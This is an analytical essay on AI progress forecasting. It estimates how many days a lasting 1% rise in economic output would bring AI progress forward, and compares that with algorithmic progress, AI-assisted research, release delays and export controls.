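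Several research groups have run experiments of the first kind in 2026, mostly on other problems. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to rebuild Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. The version built by one agent passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Each doubling of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that.

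Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared different ways of organising up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, ranging from faster chip software to formal mathematics. When the agents worked separately and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain from 100 agents. When the agents worked as one large team, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried this.

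With the same 100 agents split into ten teams of ten, the best team beat the single large team by 8% to 30% on those four tasks. Across all 12 tasks, the best team scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 agents working alone. The agents and their running time were the same, so the improvement came from how they were organised. In Trammell's terms, Wang and colleagues raised the limit for these tasks by finding a better way to divide the work.

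They explain the result with a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the best of *N* independent attempts is roughly:

best score ≈ μ + *s* × √(2 ln *N*)

More attempts raise the expected best score, but very slowly. Going from 100 attempts to 101 adds about 0.003 standard deviations. Teamwork raises the mean score, μ, because members share discoveries, and having several teams keeps some of the benefit of separate attempts.

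Results on AI research itself are mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents in parallel did better than one on three out of four tasks, by 21% in one case. Additional agents brought no gain on the fourth task, nanochat, which involves improving the training of a small language model. The agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) did make progress on nanochat by forming three teams for different parts of the problem, and they found seven improvements across several lines of research. Dividing the problem in advance makes it less likely that everyone has the same idea.

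Specialisation also helped in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), where agents wrote software for AI chips. Agents with different roles who shared what they learned wrote programs that ran in 2% to 28% less time than those written by agents working independently. Agents who shared what they learned but had no separate roles did worse in every comparison.

None of these scores can be converted directly into λ. A score that can't exceed 100% has to level off, even if discoveries keep coming at the same rate, and the last few tests are often the hardest to pass. Trammell warns that experiments have to separate the diminishing returns to parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. A better measure would be how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result. *ENPIRE* (2026) comes closer to this: each agent had its own robot to test ideas on, and adding more agent-robot pairs greatly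 reduced the time they needed to find a reliable way of training the robots.

Much larger groups have also succeeded. According to *Avalon-M1*, about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked at once to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the additional agents helped.

### Does economic growth make research more parallel?

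Katja Grace, who replied to Yudkowsky in 2013, thought that economic growth without more people makes research less parallel, because each researcher gets more done before a newcomer takes over. Even growth that seems unrelated to science can have this effect. Her examples are robotic cars and more efficient coffee cup lids, which leave researchers more time to think.

Wages strengthen her argument. If everyone in the economy becomes 1% more productive and earns 1% more, a lab whose budget also rises by 1% can hire only as many researchers as before. If output rises instead because there are 1% more people, wages stay about the same, and the lab can hire 1% more researchers.

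Making researchers faster speeds up research more than increasing their number by the same proportion, because the penalty for working in parallel applies only to the number of researchers. Forethought considers what would happen if AI replaced each researcher with 30 equally good ones, each thinking 30 times as fast. With its central values, the larger number speeds up software progress 2.8 times and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5 times. By the same reasoning, 1% more researchers speed up discovery by 0.3%, and the same researchers working 1% faster speed it up by 0.5%.

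A more productive economy doesn't automatically make AI researchers faster. If farms or car factories become more efficient, researchers get cheaper food and cars, but they don't think or program any faster. They also have to wait for their experiments. If a researcher spends half of each week waiting for results, working 1% faster shortens the total time for work and waiting by only about 0.5%.

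AI research has recently grown by adding more people working in parallel. OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly doubled their staff each year, and new employees have to learn the subject from the beginning. Grace's argument doesn't apply to this growth, but the growth has little to do with the economy as a whole. Labs hired so many people because investors came to expect much more from AI. Grace is probably right that an additional 1% of output would not bring in many more people.

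Machines can let a lab do more research at once or finish each step sooner. A lab that buys 1% more chips can run 1% more experiments side by side. If its chips become 1% faster instead, every experiment finishes about 1% sooner, and so does a long series of experiments that depend on one another. A larger budget mostly buys more chips, while progress in the chip industry also makes them faster. AI agents do both, because labs can run thousands at once and each one can write code much faster than a person.

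AI agents sometimes make more progress working in parallel than working for longer. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, giving an agent 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score by only 0.7 points, while having two agents work together for 6 hours, at the same cost, raised it by 5.4 points. Agents tend to get stuck in long sessions, and in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, teams that periodically cleared their memories did better on some tasks. A fresh start sometimes helped these agents, whereas Grace counts it as a loss when a newcomer replaces someone who knows the subject.

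The kind of growth can matter more than its size for Yudkowsky's worry about safety research. In the earlier example, where safe AI needs six insights in a fixed order, 1% more people would shorten the safety researchers' twelve-month lead by three months. If growth made everyone 1% faster, both sides would finish about three months earlier, and the safety researchers would keep almost their entire lead.

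## By how many days would a 1% boost bring AI progress forward?

A lasting 1% boost in output would probably bring AI progress forward by three or four days. The effect is small because AI labs are expanding quickly. If a lab's research inputs grow 2.2-fold a year, they grow by 1% every four or five days, so the boost gives the lab only the inputs it would have had within a week anyway.

### From per cent to days

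Suppose that research inputs, *R*, grow steadily from a starting level *R*₀ at a continuous rate *g*:

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × e^(*gt*)

The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so inputs that double every year have a *g* of ln 2, or 0.69. If a boost makes inputs larger by a fraction *x* at every date, the new path is:

(1 + *x*) × *R*₀ × e^(*gt*) = *R*₀ × e^(*g*(*t* + *s*)), where *s* = ln(1 + *x*) / *g*

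At any time *t*, the boosted lab has the inputs that it would otherwise have had *s* years later. Once its algorithms have adjusted, it also reaches each level of ability *s* years sooner:

time shift = ln(1 + *x*) / *g*

For a 1% boost, ln(1.01) is 0.00995. With 2.2-fold annual growth, *g* is 0.79, so the time shift is 0.00995 / 0.79 = 0.0126 years, or 4.6 days. The table's other columns use pass-throughs of 0.5 and 2, where 1% more output leads to 0.5% or 2% more inputs.

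| Yearly growth of inputs | 0.5% more inputs | 1% more inputs | 2% more inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 1.1 days | 2.3 days | 4.5 days |
| Fourfold | 1.3 days | 2.6 days | 5.2 days |
| Threefold | 1.7 days | 3.3 days | 6.6 days |
| 2.2-fold | 2.3 days | 4.6 days | 9.2 days |
| Twofold | 2.6 days | 5.2 days | 10.4 days |
| 20% | 10 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| 5% | 37 days | 74 days | 148 days |

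If 1% more spending eventually buys only 0.9% more people and machines, the 4.6 days become just over four.

### Why λ and β cancel

The formula does not include λ, the parallelisation exponent, or β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. This is useful because neither value is known well.

Whitfill and colleagues show that, in the model of discovery, when inputs grow at a steady rate *g*, algorithm quality eventually grows at a rate of (λ/β) × *g*. A lasting boost to inputs of a fraction *x* eventually raises the logarithm of algorithm quality by (λ/β) × ln(1 + *x*). Dividing this gain by the growth rate cancels λ/β and gives a time shift of ln(1 + *x*)/*g*.

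With Forethought's central values, for example, λ/β is 2.4, so a 1% boost eventually makes algorithms 2.4% better. When inputs grow 2.2-fold a year, algorithms improve 6.6-fold a year and would gain that 2.4% in 4.6 days without the boost. If λ/β is 0.95, the estimate for OpenAI, the boost eventually makes algorithms only 0.95% better. But algorithms also improve more slowly, about 2.1-fold a year, so the boost again brings progress forward by 4.6 days.

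The time shift also doesn't depend on the relationship between effective compute and ability. If the same effective compute arrives four days sooner, so does the ability that comes with it. Whitfill and colleagues studied this relationship in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose larger and smaller versions use the same methods. The length of task that a model could handle rose fairly steadily with training compute but levelled off a little among the largest models. This levelling off affects predictions of when AI will manage month-long tasks, but it doesn't change the time shift as long as inputs keep growing at the same rate.

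METR's measurements allow a rough check on the formula. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same pace. If, as these similar rates suggest, 1% more compute lets AI complete tasks about 1% longer, the boost would bring progress forward by three days. For a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours, 1% is an hour and forty minutes.

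### How fast are research inputs growing?

Computing power at the leading labs has been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but dollars are only a rough guide to computing power because rental prices change.

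Staff numbers have grown more slowly. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 during 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure, but Mint reports that its revenue grew about 13-fold in a year while revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. Its staff must therefore have grown about 2.8-fold.

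| Input | Yearly growth | Time shift from 1% more |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research computing, in dollars | 4.9-fold | 2.3 days |
| OpenAI's computing power | Fourfold | 2.6 days |
| Anthropic's staff | About 2.8-fold | 3.5 days |
| OpenAI's staff, planned for 2026 | Nearly twofold | About 5 days |
| OpenAI's staff, as estimated in 2025 | 1.6-fold | 7.7 days |

To combine computing power and staff, one has to decide how much each contributes. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour a weight of 0.67 and computing the remaining 0.33. With computing growing fourfold and staff 1.6-fold, combined inputs grow by:

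4^0.33 × 1.6^0.67 ≈ 2.2

If OpenAI's staff doubles instead, combined growth is 2.5-fold. Anthropic's figures give about 3.4-fold growth. The 2.2-fold and threefold rows of the first table therefore fit late 2026 best, and the 2.2-fold row is more cautious because its staff figure is older. Combined growth is also about threefold if labour has a smaller weight. With a weight of 0.28, which is labour's share of research costs at Z.ai, fourfold growth in computing and 1.6-fold growth in staff give 3.1-fold growth.

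If researchers have become a smaller fraction of the staff, research labour has grown more slowly than these employee counts, and the time shift is a little longer.

The fivefold row is harder to justify. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. But recent models don't all follow this trend. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about five times 10^26. Kaplan also pointed out that reinforcement learning had made models much more capable without improving the usual measure of how well they predict text.

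The pass-through from economic output to AI spending is more uncertain than the growth rate of AI inputs. If the pass-through is between 0.5 and 2, a tenth of the extra money is lost to higher prices, and inputs grow between 2.2-fold and fivefold a year, a 1% boost would bring AI progress forward by one to eight days.

### What happens if growth slows

If the growth rate of inputs changes over time, how many days sooner a given advance arrives depends mainly on how fast inputs are growing at that point. A lab with a 1% lead in inputs is ahead by more days when inputs are growing slowly.

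The labs will probably grow more slowly once they can no longer take a larger share of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 1% more inputs would bring AI progress forward by four days. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

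Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes how the labs' revenue growth might slow as they approach the size of the world's largest companies, from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, then to 20–30%. If growth in research inputs slowed in the same way, 1% more inputs would bring progress forward by about 5 days at twofold growth, 9 days at 50%, and 14 to 20 days at 20–30%. The shift would get larger largely because AI progress as a whole would be slower.

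### The first few years

The formula gives the time shift after algorithms have caught up with the larger inputs. More training compute helps as soon as a lab uses it in a finished model, but better algorithms come from research that has built up over years. The lab's extra researchers and chips have not yet produced any additional discoveries on the day the boost begins.

If algorithms were improving steadily before the boost, their time shift after *t* years is:

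(ln(1 + *x*) / *g*) × (1 − e^(−λ*gt*))

The parallelisation exponent λ is back, because it determines how quickly the lead builds up. β is still absent. For 1% more inputs and 2.2-fold growth, algorithms are ahead by:

| λ | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 day | 2.3 days | 3.2 days | 4.6 days |
| 0.6 | 1.7 days | 3.5 days | 4.2 days | 4.6 days |
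| 1 | 2.5 days | 4.2 days | 4.5 days | 4.6 days |

Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment "on the order of months". The formula above gives a half-life of ln 2 / (λ*g*), which is six months if inputs grow fourfold a year and λ is 1, or about eighteen months if they grow 2.2-fold a year and λ is 0.6.

If higher prices and waiting times limit the rise in inputs to between 0.1% and 0.4% in the first year, and λ is 0.6, algorithms will be 4 to 17 hours ahead by the end of that year. The boost would barely change the date of an advance due next year.

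The boost's starting date matters less as time passes. If output had been 1% higher ever since Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about it in 2013, AI in late 2026 would be ahead by about as many days as if the boost had begun in 2019.

### When λ and β matter after all

The cancellation is exact only if all inputs grow at the same rate. In practice, compute has been growing faster than staff. Suppose that training and experimental compute both grow fourfold a year, staff grow 1.6-fold and labour has a weight of 0.67. With 1% more of every input, a given level of effective compute is eventually reached 3.3 days sooner if λ/β is 0.95, and 3.8 days sooner if it is 2.4. When λ/β is 0.95, the additional compute accounts for about 2.2 of the 3.3 days and the additional staff for 1.1, so a boost that paid only for hiring would bring progress forward by about a day.

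λ/β also matters if algorithms have been improving at a different rate from the one the model predicts. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from METR's data that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 0.95% gain is worth 2.7 days and the 2.4% gain 6.9 days. But the margin of error on the 3.5 runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so this is weak evidence against the simpler formula.

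Algorithmic progress may come mostly from using more computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may result from larger training budgets, because some methods save far more computing in large models than in small ones. If so, a small increase in training compute would bring some of the gains from known methods even before any new discoveries. The growth rate of training compute would then be the right one for converting a 1% boost into days, giving 2.3 days if compute grows fivefold a year and 2.6 days if it grows fourfold.

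The boost has a smaller effect in a variant model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. This variant assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Algorithmic progress then depends on how many such experiments a lab can run, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. If a lab uses 1% more of both, each experiment gets 1% bigger and their number stays the same. The boost could still improve algorithms by paying for more researchers, but not if extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, only the larger training runs would help. With training compute growing fourfold and algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, they would bring AI progress forward by about 1.4 days.

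If research had already reached a ceiling on useful parallel work, the boost would likewise help at first only through larger training runs.

### If AI speeds up its own development

AI systems now do part of the research, so better AI speeds up further progress. In the model, this feedback has the same effect as a smaller β. It magnifies the gain from a small boost but also speeds up the trend, so the eventual time shift stays the same. *g* should therefore include only growth in the inputs that labs buy, and not the growth in research labour that comes from AI getting better.

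This works until the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computing. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that happens when a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of new improvements by more than 1%, counting both the direct effect of existing ideas on new ones and the help from more capable AI. In a rough calibration on Epoch AI's index of AI ability, progress sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and it seems to be rising.

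Past that threshold, the formula fails because there is no steady path to compare with. But the time shift needn't become large. Suppose that a lab's staff and computing stop growing, and that its AI takes two years to improve itself to some very high level. With a λ of 0.6, 1% more inputs would make every stage of research about 0.6% faster, and AI would reach that level about four days sooner. Near the end, the difference in ability between the two paths could grow dramatically, but one path would still be only a few days ahead of the other.

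Anthropic's recent progress is evidence that the feedback is getting stronger. METR found that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. When progress suddenly speeds up like this, a small boost at first brings it forward by fewer days, because the feedback takes time to magnify the boost's effect.

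### A one-year boost and a faster-growing economy

A temporary boost has a much smaller effect, and the lead it creates fades. With a λ of 0.5 and a *g* of 1.5 (inputs growing about 4.5-fold a year), a 1% boost to inputs that lasts one year puts algorithms 1.3 days ahead when it ends. Three years later, they are about 3 hours ahead.

Labs keep the extra discoveries, but they do far more research in each later year, so the same head start equals fewer and fewer days of work. The lead shrinks by more than half every year.

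A higher λ makes the lead larger at first but also makes it shrink faster. If λ is 1, the lead is 1.9 days at the end of the boost and half an hour three years later. If λ is 0.3, the lead is 0.9 days at the end of the boost and over 5 hours three years later. When research divides well among people, the additional researchers achieve more, but without the boost, the much larger workforce of later years would also make up for their missing work sooner.

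Christiano's million visiting knowledge workers would have had this kind of effect if they had raised AI research inputs by 1% and made no other lasting change. This supports his suspicion that a boost to output in 2013 alone did little to advance AI.

A boost to the growth rate has a larger effect. One extra percentage point of growth every year makes output about 10% larger after ten years. If AI inputs rise in proportion, the logarithm of the gap is about 0.1. When inputs grow 2.2-fold a year, their logarithm rises by 0.79 a year, so dividing 0.1 by 0.79 puts them about 46 days ahead. Algorithms would be only about 37 days ahead, because they lag behind inputs and the gap in inputs keeps widening.

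However, the economy could hardly pay for inputs to grow 2.2-fold a year for ten years, which would make them about 2,700 times as large as today. If their growth had slowed to 20% a year by then, a 10% lead would be worth about 200 days once algorithms had caught up.

### Wei Dai's slow-growing field

In 2013, people could reasonably have expected a much larger effect. In the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Wei Dai gave an example in which unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and people do 10 units a year. Without economic growth, they would finish in 100 years. He estimated that they would finish in about 35 years if the economy grew by 5% a year and AI work grew with it.

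Treating growth as continuous, the time *T* follows from adding up all the work:

10 × (e^(0.05*T*) − 1) / 0.05 = 1,000

This makes e^(0.05*T*) equal to 6 and *T* equal to 35.8 years. The three kinds of boost then differ enormously:

| Change to AI work | Time to finish | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 years | – |
| 1% more in the first year only | 35.8 years | 15 hours |
| 1% more every year | 35.7 years | 60 days |
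| 6% growth instead of 5% | 32.4 years | 3.4 years |

The 60-day figure is somewhat lower than the 73 days the formula gives for a continuous rate of 5%, because the lead is still growing when the work is finished.

A boost saves more time in slow-growing fields because the final year's work makes up a smaller part of the total. In Wei Dai's example, people do about 60 units of work a year at the end. A lasting 1% boost adds nearly 10 units over the whole period, which saves about two months at that pace. If AI work instead grew fourfold a year from the same starting point, they would finish in 3.6 years and the boost would save 2.6 days. With no growth, the boost would save a year.

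The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example, in which a 1% boost shortened the safety researchers' twelve-month lead by three months. That example assumed that people put the same effort into AI every year for 25 years. If their effort grew by 5% a year, the boost would shorten the lead by about seven weeks. If their effort doubled every year, the boost would shorten it by five days.

Wei Dai also supposed that friendly AI takes 2,000 units of work and that people do only 1 unit a year. He let this work grow at the same 5%, so it stays at a tenth of the work on unfriendly AI. Safety researchers have therefore done 100 units when unfriendly AI arrives, whether that takes 100 years or 36. In this example, faster growth doesn't change how much safety work gets done, but it leaves less time for something else to change.

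## How does a 1% boost compare with other influences on the pace of AI?

A lasting 1% boost in output brings AI progress forward by three or four days, which is small compared with most other influences. Better algorithms and AI's own help with research each bring progress forward by months for every year they last, and recent decisions by the US government and OpenAI have kept new models from customers for weeks.

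When something makes progress faster or slower for a while, the time shift is:

time shift = (new speed / old speed − 1) × how long the new speed lasts

A year at double speed brings AI forward by a year, because it produces two years of progress at the old pace. A year in which all AI progress runs 1% faster brings it forward by 3.65 days, about as much as the lasting boost to output does in total. If something adds a fixed amount of ability, the time shift in years is that amount divided by the usual yearly gain.

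### Better algorithms

Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The original March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 points a year.

To separate algorithms from computing power, they fitted a simple equation:

ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

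Here *k* measures how much extra compute improves a model's ability, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing larger and smaller models within each generation of Meta's Llama. With *k* at 0.168, *b* has risen by about 0.3 a year, so a lab could match last year's best model with about a sixth of the training compute (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

If algorithms had stopped improving for a year while compute kept growing, the best models would have gained only about 0.25 points and ended the year six and a half months behind. The result depends on which Llama generation supplies the value of *k*:

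| Models used to estimate *k* | Yearly fall in compute needed | Progress from algorithms per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 5.7 months |
| Llama | 5-fold | 6.5 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 8.7 months |

The middle column varies by a factor of five, but the last by only about half. If compute adds less ability than expected, algorithms must have saved more compute to explain the same progress, but each saving also adds less ability. With all the uncertainty included, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed fell by anywhere from nothing to 50-fold, and that algorithms add between 0.1 and 0.5 points a year, or 2 to 11 months.

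Other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year between 2023 and 2025. It tracks models that reached each level with less compute than any earlier model, and many of these were catching up with larger models instead of advancing the frontier. Catching up is probably easier, partly because a small model can be trained on a larger one's answers. Ho and colleagues excluded these catch-up models.

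By the same equation, a new method that halves the compute needed for training adds 0.12 points, or about two and a half months. A method that saves just 3% of that compute has the same effect as the 1% boost to output.

In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Part of his evidence is a comparison of models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. According to ITHome, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3.

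Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trained o3 to reason at length before answering. Since such reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their best score on the original index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for other models, according to Epoch AI. If the two versions of the index have the same scale, o3's 12-point lead over GPT-4.5 equals about ten months of progress at the faster rate. But reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power, so better methods explain only part of the lead.

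Reasoning models may also have sped up the whole field. Epoch AI found that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, which would bring AI forward by about 11 months for every year the faster pace lasted. METR's measure of task length shows an acceleration of 40%, or about five months per year. The first reasoning models came out five months after April 2024, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else contributed.

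### Cheaper AI

Better algorithms also make existing abilities cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

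For someone whose budget is 1% larger, a given ability becomes affordable sooner by:

ln(1.01) / ln(13) = 0.0039 years, or 1.4 days

In one year, falling prices let customers buy 13 times as much AI for the same money. In an economy growing by 3% a year, customers would take almost 90 years to become 13 times as rich.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in prices, 5- to 10-fold a year, based on data from April 2024 to November 2025. At that rate, having 1% more money is equivalent to waiting about two days for prices to fall. More efficient algorithms account for roughly a threefold fall per year, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest.

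The price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new. The average fall is 47% a quarter, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full study behind Roodman and Bye's summary. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. One per cent more money is therefore worth less than a day of falling prices for the newest abilities and more than two days for older ones. Customers save less than these figures suggest, because they don't switch to the cheapest model every time one appears, and companies may train models specifically for the benchmarks.

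The days saved by lower prices aren't directly comparable with the three or four days from a larger economy, because they measure how much sooner people can afford an ability that already exists, not how much sooner a lab first achieves it. But lower prices do help research when they make a lab's own agents cheaper to run.

### AI's help with AI research

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled rests on 11 weeks with the company's internal data and applies to well-specified tasks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

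METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A year at double speed brings progress forward by 12 months, so AI's share is almost 10 months. If the true speed is between 1.3 and 3 times the old one, AI's share is between 3 and 19 months.

Outsiders can't easily check the doubling because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the reasons for the speed-up could give others "a road map", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's index may also exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

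Including unreleased models also changes the estimate. An earlier estimate by Anthropic, which left out the newest internal models, was 1.7 instead of 1.9, a difference equivalent to more than two months per year.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. If so, the time shift from AI at Google DeepMind would be close to zero. But in an interview published in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.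 The two companies may have used AI differently, or Google's acceleration may have been too recent to show in its index.

Individual researchers report much larger gains than their companies do. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in spring 2026, estimates that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic has sped up by a factor of about 1.6. METR's Thomas Kwa thinks the factor is higher. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

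If labour and compute have equal weights in the model of discovery, making researchers 1.6 times as fast multiplies the speed of discovery by the square root of 1.6, an increase of about 26%. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms supply a little over half of all progress, so AI as a whole gains about 1.7 months of progress per year. With researchers twice as fast, it gains 2.7 months.

Both figures are far below the 10 months from METR's assessment. To gain that much in this model, Anthropic's researchers would have to be about six times as fast, or four times if algorithms supply 80% of progress. Both speedups are between Kwa's lower limit and the staff's estimate. AI may also help in ways the model leaves out, such as by running experiments that nobody had time for before.

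Choosing better experiments is another way to speed up research. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each of eight open-ended tasks. If a lab made all its research decisions that much better, the effect would be like having 2.3 times the experimental compute. With the model's central values, discovery would run 28% faster, and AI progress would come forward by almost two months per year. This estimate is probably too high, because a leading lab's researchers may choose experiments better than the recruited experts did, and the tasks were much smaller than the experiments that precede a new frontier model.

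### Delays to release

A lab can keep using a model it has withdrawn from customers, so delaying a release needn't delay research. According to The Indian Express, the models behind Anthropic's acceleration included three that had finished training between July and October 2026 but were still unreleased.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare describes this in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers lost access for 19 days, about five times as long as the shift in timing from a 1% boost in output.

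The withdrawal could still have affected research by reducing Anthropic's income. If the company lost a fifth of its sales during those 19 days, it lost about 1% of a year's revenue. If research inputs fell by 1% for a year as a result, algorithms would end the year about a day behind. This probably overstates the delay, since Anthropic still had plenty of investors' money. The withdrawal could even have helped research a little if the company had used the idle chips for experiments.

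OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned October release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by 17 November, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of it. If the newer model was at least as capable, customers waited less than seven weeks longer than planned. It is harder to say how much research time OpenAI lost. Its researchers may have spent some weeks correcting the problem, but what they learned could also have improved the next model.

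### Delays to research

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes his plan, which begins with independent evaluators inside the labs and continues with agreements among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea of pacing.

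If every lab progressed 10% more slowly for a year, AI would arrive about five weeks later. A 1% slowdown would cancel the effect of a 1% larger economy. So far, there is little sign of either slowdown. METR was still examining Anthropic when Amodei published his essay, and it found progress running at double the old pace in October.

Kaplan has suggested that labs wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. If METR's central figures are right, Anthropic would lose about 24 days of progress at the old pace if it went a month without any help from AI. Waiting a month to use one new model would cause a much smaller loss, because researchers would still have the previous one.

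Export controls on chips can also delay research, mainly in China. If controls halved a lab's computing power, and computing power would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, the lab would be six months behind in computing. Its AI would be at most six months behind, and probably less, because it would still have its researchers.

The actual difference in computing power can be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A developer with 7% of the compute needs algorithms that are 14 times as efficient to train an equally capable model. Achieving that efficiency gain takes about 18 months at Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, and 8 to 12 months at MIRI's rates for catching up.

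Chinese models are closer to the frontier than this suggests. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public models in December 2026. Chinese companies don't depend on one data centre, and they can learn from what others have released.

Export controls can't explain the whole gap, because Chinese labs might have had less computing power even without them. The controls also don't necessarily slow progress on the world's most advanced AI, since they might leave a few more chips for American labs.

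### What forecasters assume about output

AI forecasts used to depend more directly on the economy. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when someone would be willing to pay for it. She capped spending on the largest training run at a share of GDP. Her median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, was 2050.

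In a forecast like Cotra's, a 1% larger economy makes no difference until spending reaches the limit. After that, the largest training run can cost 1% more. If output grows by 3% and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the extra spending brings AI forward by about 12 days if algorithms don't improve, or by less than two days if they improve sixfold a year.

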